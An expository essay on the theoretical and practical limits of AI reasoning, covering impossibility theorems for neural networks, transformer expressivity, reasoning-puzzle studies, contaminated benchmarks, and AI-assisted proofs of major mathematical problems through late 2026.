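A theorem from the late 1980s guarantees that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs, but it doesn't provide a way to find that network. Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen proved in 2022 that for some problems, accurate and stable networks exist but no algorithm can compute them from the training data, however long it runs. A network is stable if a small change in the input doesn't ruin the output.

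The problems come from scientific computing. A medical scanner, for example, takes fewer measurements than there are points in the image, so many images fit the data. Software picks one by minimising a quantity that is smaller for simpler images. A much smaller problem of the same type shows what can go wrong. The task is to find x and y that satisfy ax + by = 1 and make |x| + |y| as small as possible, where a and b are given numbers close to 1.

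The best choice is x = 1/a and y = 0 if a is larger than b, and x = 0 and y = 1/b if b is larger. If a and b are equal, any split between x and y is equally good, provided neither is negative. Suppose an algorithm reads a and b one decimal place at a time and finds 1.000... for both. It has to answer after finitely many digits, say a thousand. If it puts at least half of the total on x, the next digit could make b the larger, and x should have been 0. If it puts more than half on y, the next digit could make a the larger, and y should have been 0. So for some inputs every algorithm is wrong by about a half or more, even though a correct answer always exists.

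Colbrook and colleagues proved that, for some problems, no algorithm can compute a neural network that is correct to five digits with a probability above one half. An algorithm can compute one that is correct to four digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need. Three digits take only a small, fixed amount of data. The same pattern holds if five is replaced by any whole number above two, with four and three changed to match.

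The result doesn't cover every problem of this kind. Colbrook and colleagues also found conditions under which an algorithm can compute a stable network, and they built such networks for reconstructing images. Under these conditions, the number of layers grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits.

They connected their work to a question from the mathematician Steve Smale's 1998 list of problems for the next century: what are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human? The theorem gives people no advantage, because a person calculating from the same digits faces the same difficulty. It also has little bearing on proofs. The difficulty arises because no finite number of digits determines a real number exactly, while a proof consists of symbols that a machine can read without error.

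### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in parallel through a series of layers. Each pass produces one new token. The number of layers is the same however long or difficult the question is, so a single pass allows only a limited number of calculations that depend on one another.

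In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal assumed that the precision of a transformer's arithmetic grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. They showed that a circuit with a fixed number of layers could make any decision such a transformer makes in one pass. Each gate in the circuit only checks whether enough of its inputs are on.

Such circuits probably can't follow a shuffle. Suppose five different cups stand in a row, and the task is to work out where each one ends up after a list of instructions such as "swap the second and the fifth". The obvious method is to go through the swaps in order, but a transformer with 100 layers can't devote a layer to each of 10,000 swaps. Cleverer methods can combine many swaps at once, but David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that no circuit of this kind can handle lists of every length, unless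 two classes of problem that theorists expect to be different are the same.

The limit applies to one pass, but language models usually make many. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, every new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) shows that such intermediate steps add little if their number is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. A number proportional to the length itself is enough for tasks like the cups. If the number can be any polynomial in the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, under some technical assumptions. Jorge Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a transformer with unlimited steps and perfectly precise arithmetic can compute anything a Turing machine can.

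People are in a similar position. Few could follow 40 swaps in their heads, but almost anyone could do it with a pencil.

These theorems are about what some setting of a transformer's connection strengths could do. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that the model will make no slips over thousands of steps. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, compares neural networks to fast, intuitive human thinking and argues that they have to work with a separate component that follows explicit rules. Models that can write and run programs already have such a component, and can use a few lines of code to carry out 10,000 swaps.

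### The "Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested whether models that write out long reasoning can use it reliably. They gave several models four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other two puzzles were a jumping game with checkers and a task about rearranging stacks of blocks.

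Ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones. Both failed completely on large ones, and accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had fallen to about zero by ten discs. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made almost no difference.

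Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as an author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that contained errors, but some of its points were correct. The Apple team had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and marked the models wrong for not solving them. The solutions to the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles were also too long for the models to write out. A puzzle with 15 discs takes 32,767 moves, which would fill more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens a move, and the models were limited to 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves, the models wrote correct ones.

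Lack of space doesn't explain the failures at ten discs, because the 1,023 moves would easily have fitted. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in July 2025 and let a model work through the Tower of Hanoi in stages, but it still began to fail at about eight discs. It did solve River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when solutions existed.

A sudden collapse doesn't have to mean that the model has no grasp of the method. If a single wrong move spoils the answer, a small and constant error rate is enough to produce one:

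| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer with 1 error per 100 moves | With 1 error per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

This doesn't account for all of Apple's results. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi before its first mistake, but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves to solve. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that its training data contained few examples of the second puzzle. Another explanation is also needed for why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

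If the errors are mostly slips, checking should fix them. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small language model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single error. They gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time, and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each answer has a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent. If the winner needs a lead of three votes, a wrong move would be chosen about once in 124 million moves, and the chance of any mistake in the whole solution would be below 1 per cent.

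That experiment tested whether a system of models can carry out a known method, not whether it can discover one. But the Apple team had been most surprised by the models' failure to carry out a known method.

### Complex systems and a losing gamble

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith think that better training and checking can never be enough to produce a human-level reasoner. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. Such systems evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. A computer can run only mathematical models, and they hold that no mathematical model can capture such a system. Their October 2026 paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, bases this claim on ergodicity.

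A process is ergodic if the average over a long time for one case equals the average over many cases at one time. Rolling a die is an example. If one person rolls a die 10,000 times, the average will be about 3.5, the same as the average across 10,000 people who each roll once.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, a loss of about 5 per cent a round. For players who start with $100, the two averages move apart quickly:

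| Rounds | Average over all possible outcomes | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90.00 |
| 20 | $265.33 | $34.87 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

A few extremely lucky players account for most of the average, and nearly everyone else is ruined. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge a typical player's outcome.

Training a machine learning model reduces its errors on past examples, but learning theory guarantees good results on new examples only if they come from the same source as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future always contains cases that the past didn't represent. If so, low training error doesn't guarantee that the model will perform well later.

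The gamble doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but a few lines of mathematics describe it completely, and a program could learn the rules from a record of past rounds. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. If so, their argument depends on that lack of regularity, and non-ergodicity alone isn't enough. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that language models capture most of the syntax of human language, so language clearly has some regularity.

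People also have only the past to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without preparation, and they define intelligence as this ability. They don't explain how the brain does it, so their account gives no particular reason to think a machine couldn't do it too.

### Rapaport's criticism

The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, criticises Landgrebe and Smith's book for conflating the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems with the stronger claim that no method of modelling them could exist. The book's conclusion depends on the stronger claim, which Landgrebe and Smith compare to the proven result that no algorithm solves the halting problem. But Rapaport finds no such proof in the book. It gives evidence that present methods fail, often with qualifications such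 as "any known type of mathematical model".

Landgrebe and Smith reply in the book that a new method would require a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading scientists have ruled this out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that nobody could have foreseen calculus before it was invented either. He also points out that a textbook on complex systems they rely on contradicts them, because it describes such systems as algorithmic and holds that scientists can understand them.

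Rapaport also objects that an intelligent machine wouldn't need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars, for instance, need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers have no such proof, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be good enough. Rapaport goes further and argues that every useful model has to leave things out, because an agent that tried to take in everything could never act. People manage with incomplete knowledge of a complicated world, so he sees no reason why a machine could not.

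The 2026 paper answers a different objection, that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and couldn't predict an open environment. That may be true, but people can't predict an open environment either. A simulation that talked and solved problems as well as the person it simulated would be a human-level reasoner, even if its history soon diverged from that person's.

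### Contaminated benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to people who point to AI systems' rising scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. The best models had reached about 80 per cent on a subset called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the subset. Some models could reproduce the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the answers had been in their training data.

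OpenAI had also examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests make the models look worse than they are, although Landgrebe and Smith count this finding against the models. Because leaked answers have the opposite effect, the models' true ability could be above or below the published score.

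SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, included private code to prevent test problems from leaking into training data. When it appeared in 2025, leading models scored about 23 per cent, while similar models were scoring above 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap arose because the new problems were longer and harder. They also report that some models could guess the incorrect options that researchers had hidden in multiple-choice tests, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found that no method of detecting such leaks was always reliable.

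They conclude that the benchmarks support claims of general intelligence much less than the scores appear to, but they acknowledge that flawed tests don't show such intelligence is impossible. They predict that machines will fail if testers keep writing new problems and keep them out of the training data, because machines can't handle sequences of symbols that weren't in that data. Computer-checked proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before directly test this prediction, since no training data could have contained them.

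### Whether a better reasoner has to resemble a human one

Van Rooij and colleagues and Landgrebe and Smith both discuss machines that reproduce something human. Ingenia's program must behave as people do, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that building a machine with human-level intelligence requires emulating the human brain and nervous system. Rapaport rejects that requirement, distinguishing emulating a process, which means copying how it works in detail, from simulating it, which only requires the same results. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people still don't understand feathers, but can fly.

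A machine doesn't even need to reach the same results as people to reason better than they do. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any record of human games, and became far stronger than any person. A system can learn mathematics in a similar way, because a proof assistant can check whether its proofs are valid without comparing them to anything a person wrote. Learning in this way is a different problem from the one in the Ingenia theorem, so the theorem wouldn't apply even if its proof were repaired.

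Some human abilities depend on knowing people well. Landgrebe and Smith emphasise conversation, in which the speakers' intentions keep changing. A machine that couldn't follow those changes would be a poor negotiator or teacher, even if it were good at proving theorems. For those tasks, doing well may depend partly on resembling people.

Too close a resemblance to people would be a drawback in reasoning, because a program that imitated human behaviour perfectly would fail Wason's card task about as often as people do.

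## Whether finding proofs stays hard for machines

Dean and Naibo's argument applies to any machine that looks for proofs, whatever its design or training. When they wrote in 2024, they knew of no famous open question in mathematics that a computer had settled. By December 2026, AI systems had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and settle several other famous questions, so it is now possible to tell which parts of the argument hold.

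### The basic argument

In a 1921 lecture, the logician Heinrich Behmann compared a general method for finding proofs to the philosopher's stone and thought it would turn all of mathematics into "one enormous triviality". Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. Researchers still hoped that computers would find many proofs without one, and in 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

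Rabin argued against this optimism in the 1974 lecture on "theoretical impediments" to AI, suggesting that every general-purpose theorem prover would run into the same trouble as programs that decide statements about addition. Dean and Naibo's updated version, which they call the basic argument, runs roughly as follows:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The difficulty of the general problem, "does this statement follow from these axioms?", is a good measure of how hard it is to find proofs.
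3. For the axioms mathematicians use, the general problem is extremely hard.
4. No computer that people can build and use will solve every instance of such a hard problem.
5. So AI will not make it much easier to settle open questions.

Step 3 is well supported, because the general problem is undecidable for any consistent set of axioms that a machine can list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. To support step 4, Dean and Naibo consider whether neural networks might cope by doing many calculations at once. A chip has a fixed number of processors, so it can speed up a search only by a fixed factor, while the number of cases grows exponentially.

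Step 2 is less secure, because it treats the difficulty of an infinite family of questions as a guide to the few that people ask. Some families have easy members. Testing whether a very large number is prime usually takes a lot of work, but the Lucas–Lehmer test is a shortcut for numbers of the form 2^p − 1, where p is an odd prime. If p is 5, the number is 31. The test starts with 4, and each round squares the current number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 31. Three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, and the final 0 means that 31 is prime.

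Dean and Naibo accept that the questions mathematicians choose might also be easier or harder than most, and they know of no general attempt to find out. In a later summary of the paper, they weaken step 2 to the claim that the difficulty of the general problem only approximates the difficulty of finding proofs.

### Three questions that computers had settled

Dean and Naibo tested their argument on three cases in which a computer had settled an open question or improved on the best known answer.

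In the 1930s Herbert Robbins wrote down three equations about "or" and "not" and asked whether all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, follow from them. Winker later proved by hand that the laws follow if the equations imply that some x and y satisfy "x or y = x". In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found such an x and y, with a derivation of only 13 lines. The successful run took eight days and about 2.6 million attempts to rewrite one expression as another, after weeks of failed runs with different settings.

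The second case was a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s Ronald Graham offered $100 for determining whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this is impossible. They wrote the question as a formula with a variable for the colour of each number and two clauses for each triple, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue number.

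Their SAT solver found a suitable colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 and showed that none exists up to 7,825. The formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, far too many for a truth table. The work took more than four years of processor time, or about two days on 800 processors, and the proof filled 200 terabytes.

The third case involved a language model. In the card game SET, each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for each feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set. A version with eight features would have 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496.

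Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues found a cap set of 512 cards in work published in 2024. Their system, FunSearch, built cap sets by going through the cards in order of score and skipping any card that would complete a set. A language model repeatedly rewrote the short program that calculated the score, and the system kept the versions that produced the largest cap sets. This took about 2.5 million rounds, far fewer than the roughly 10^1975 possible collections of cards.

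Dean and Naibo classify all three as brute-force search, in which a program generates candidates and tests them with little guidance from the content of the problem. They also point out that all three results amount to existential arithmetic statements, namely that some derivation exists, that some number makes the colouring impossible, and that some cap set has 512 cards. If a statement like this is true, a long enough search will confirm it.

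Most famous open questions, by contrast, are universal statements or have a more complicated form. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every number there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2. People have usually settled such questions by reasoning from analogy, borrowing ideas from unrelated fields or inventing new theories. Dean and Naibo knew of no significant question of this kind that a computer had settled. They didn't rule it out, but thought it might be a long way off. They planned a sequel that would cover newer systems, including DeepMind's AlphaProof.

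### Why checking cases cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. In its original form, it is the claim that the zeros of the zeta function (the points in the plane where the function equals zero) all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Let σ(n) be the sum of all the numbers that divide n, including 1 and n, and let H(n) be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

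σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) × ln H(n).

For example, the divisors of 12 are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so σ(12) is 28. H(12) is about 3.103, which makes the right-hand side about 28.32. The inequality therefore holds, though only just. It is a close call for numbers with many divisors and an easy one for primes:

| n | σ(n) | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 12.83 |
| 12 | 28 | 28.32 |
| 13 | 14 | 31.00 |
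| 60 | 168 | 170.98 |

If the inequality failed for some number, calculating both sides to enough decimal places would show it. The hypothesis is therefore a universal arithmetic statement, and checking numbers one by one could refute it but never prove it.

Large amounts of favourable evidence can also mislead. A standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number gives slightly too high an answer for every large number anyone has checked, but in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it gives too low an answer infinitely often. Mathematicians expect the first such case to be near 10^316, far beyond any case-by-case search. By 2020 computers had confirmed that more than 12 trillion zeros of the zeta function lie on Riemann's line, but this does not prove the hypothesis.

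### The Navier–Stokes result and the dispute over credit

In the summer of 2026, AI systems began to settle well-known problems in quick succession. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions found by an internal model. The tokens used to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at the company's public prices. People then worked with the model to write the papers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge said that a public Claude model reproduced about half of the results within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

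The next result, far more famous and expensive, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Institute's seven prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite in a finite time. The official description lists four statements, and proving any one of them settles the problem. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, while in C and D, a flow can break down under a smooth outside force.

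OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid moving from rest. A vortex forms that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, though its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof in 88 hours, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and check it.

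People chose the problem and managed the search. They assigned the four statements to separate groups of agents and also gave them easier problems. One was the version without viscosity, the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents settled in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, moved agents there from the other prize problems, and passed useful ideas between groups.

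OpenAI's agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. The programmer Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which implies about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

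The Lean check established that the theorem is true, but not necessarily that the written proof is correct. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen find that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. A model translating a proof into Lean can replace a faulty or vague argument with a different one that works.

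The credit dispute is about where the idea of using an outside force came from. Scientific American traces the idea to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been developing their approach for about a year with the help of language models, and on 15 August they used it to show that the Euler equations can break down.

OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later connected to Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was public. At first it said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after word of the unpublished work had reached the company, and that hardly anyone else was trying to settle the problem with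 an outside force. But Buckmaster accuses nobody and doesn't claim to know how the model found its proof. If the rumour did lead OpenAI to the method, more of the agents' strategy came from people than OpenAI's account suggests.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which a fluid breaks down with no outside force. They also relied heavily on AI. Tao (2026) outlines their method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first constructs an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. The calculation alone would not have been enough, because the speeds in a computer simulation are always finite.

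### Hundreds of results in October

OpenAI released a much larger collection from an internal model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), TechSpot counted 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. If each group counts as one success, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of the problems.

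These results needed far less computing and guidance than Navier–Stokes. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

The release also contained mistakes. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. In about 38 of 290 Lean files, the theorem the computer had checked was not the one in the paper. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the right statement.

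A model may also find an old answer instead of a new one. Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 14 of them were already in earlier papers. Finding old answers can't explain the solutions to the prize problems, because those problems had no earlier proofs.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In August an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on Riemann's line, up from the previous best of 41.6 per cent. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

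Alpöge released a proof on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises the four-page note that came with it. The work ran from 6 October to 16 November and began from an analogy with a version of the hypothesis that mathematicians had long since proved. That version concerns equations in finite number systems, where arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution of the equation. A polynomial of degree 20 has at most 20 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at each solution, there are at most four solutions.

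With ordinary whole numbers, it isn't clear what "zero several times over" would mean. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating Stepanov's repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions connected with one group of symmetries into functions connected with another. The rest of the proof draws on many other parts of number theory.

Alpöge is a number theorist and contributed much more than a single prompt. Torres cites a report in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert guidance with the way OpenAI produced most of its October results. But Alpöge did not lead throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

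The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. They had answered four questions:

- Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it carefully.
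- Does the code compile? Dozens of people had compiled it without errors.
- Does the code prove that exact statement? Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found that they matched.
- Could a bug in Lean have let a false proof through? Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of these come with their own proofs that they can never accept a false one.

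Volunteers also combined the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which is related to Lagarias's and also concerns the sum of a number's divisors.

On the day Alpöge released the proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying the draft. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil reported that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

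### Two counterexamples in December

The following month, AI systems settled two more famous questions by disproving general claims. One was about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. A rotation of ordinary space, for example, moves most points but keeps every point of its axis on that axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, meaning a line, plane or larger flat part through the origin that the operator never moves points out of.

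Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded operator on such a space never stretches lengths by more than some fixed factor. For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on the standard complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space.

On 2 December Anthropic released Claude's counterexample, an operator that has no such subspace. The company's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which three checkers accepted. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement was about Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces,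 a broader class in which angles need not be defined.

The other question was the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if one can be continuously deformed to match the other, but a continuous match may have creases. In 1956 John Milnor found "exotic" spheres in seven dimensions, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. The conjecture was that no exotic spheres exist in four dimensions. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing exotic four-dimensional spheres, in six papers dated 4 December. The main result has a proof in Lean.

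### What remains of the argument

Dean and Naibo's generalisations about what computers had settled no longer hold. Two of the new results answer Clay prize problems, which Dean and Naibo had used as their best-known examples of significant questions. The new results also differ in logical form from the earlier ones:

| Result | What it establishes | Could a finite check confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
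| Robbins problem | A certain derivation exists | Yes |
| Pythagorean triples | Some number makes the colouring impossible | Yes |
| Cap sets | Some cap set has 512 cards | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Some smooth force makes a fluid break down | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Every number satisfies Lagarias's inequality | No |
| Invariant subspaces | Some operator has no invariant subspace | No |
| Four-dimensional spheres | Some sphere is exotic | No |

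Three of the new results are also claims that something exists, but a program could not have found these objects by testing candidates. Testing an operator on an infinite-dimensional space would mean ruling out infinitely many possible invariant subspaces. A computer could list candidate spheres, because each has a finite description, but showing that one is exotic means ruling out infinitely many possible smooth matches with the standard sphere.

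All seven prize problems can be restated as existential claims. "The Riemann hypothesis has a proof", for example, asserts that a certain text exists, and a machine can check any candidate. Dean and Naibo made this point, which is why they never said that a computer could not settle a prize problem. A statement's logical form therefore does little to prevent a machine from proving it. A search can in principle find a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms, so the practical question is whether a machine can search well enough.

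The 2026 searches were also more than brute force. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis began from an analogy with finite number systems and borrowed tools from other fields, which is how Dean and Naibo say people settle famous questions. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, too few to try every string of eight letters, let alone every possible proof, even if each token had been a separate guess. The size of the search is weaker evidence, because Dean and Naibo's own examples also covered only a tiny part of the possibilities.

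The general problem is still undecidable, so no computer will ever solve every instance of it. Step 2 is the weak point because it uses the difficulty of the general problem to measure how hard it is to find the proofs people want. Computers had settled no prize problem in 2024 but had done so by 2026, and the general problem was undecidable throughout. Its undecidability therefore can't explain the change, and could not have predicted how much easier proofs would become to find.

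Mathematicians' questions may be easier than typical instances because mathematicians tend to choose questions that connect with existing theory, which a prover can use. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A statement picked at random from those expressible in set theory would usually have no such literature behind it.

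But the successes may make the questions look easier than they are. About nine in ten of the problems behind the October release went unsolved, and OpenAI acknowledged in August that its model had failed on other major problems, eWeek reports. Companies also have an incentive to publicise the problems that turn out to suit their systems. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this objection applies less to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035.

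A weaker version of Dean and Naibo's conclusion is still plausible. Mathematicians can always ask new questions, so there will always be some that are hard for every reasoner. That is compatible with machines settling most of the questions that people find hard today.

### Problems that remain open

Four of the seven Clay problems were still at least partly open in late November 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet Yam News: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the mass gap half of the Yang–Mills problem. OpenAI had published partial results on the Hodge and Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjectures. Its agents had tried every open prize problem in September, but this was not a full test because OpenAI moved agents to Navier–Stokes once that problem looked more promising.

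The form of P versus NP is no reason to think that it is beyond machines. "P differs from NP" means that every fast algorithm gets some instance of satisfiability wrong. The algebraic version, which has two AI proofs that Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covered on 3 December, has a similar form. It means that for every polynomial, there is some size of grid whose permanent takes more steps to compute than the polynomial allows. But theorists had long expected the algebraic version to be easier.

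Dean and Naibo's 2024 description still fits elliptic curves. These are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists look for solutions where x and y are fractions. A line through two solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others.

Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and the record had risen only to 29 by 2024. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised it to at least 32. Quanta Magazine nevertheless titled its November report *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier. Each new record shows that a curve of at least that rank exists, which anyone can confirm by checking that the listed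 solutions are independent. Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit, and finding more curves can't prove that they do.

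## How far beyond people the limits leave room to go

Even if no theorem stops machines from matching people, the limits on reasoning might lie only slightly above human level. Researchers can measure the gap between people and the limit in some board games, because they have worked out what perfect play would achieve.

### Best human, best program and perfect play

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that a version of chess on an n × n board, with more pieces on larger boards, is EXPTIME-complete, as *Playing Games with Algorithms* explains. Deciding who can force a win from an arbitrary position is therefore as hard as any problem an algorithm can solve in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can decide this for every position, whether or not P equals NP.

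Programs nevertheless play chess far better than people. The theorem covers every position on boards of every size, while a player only has to find better moves than the opponent on a board of 64 squares. The program Stockfish is stronger than any person even on an old or cheap computer, according to its developers.

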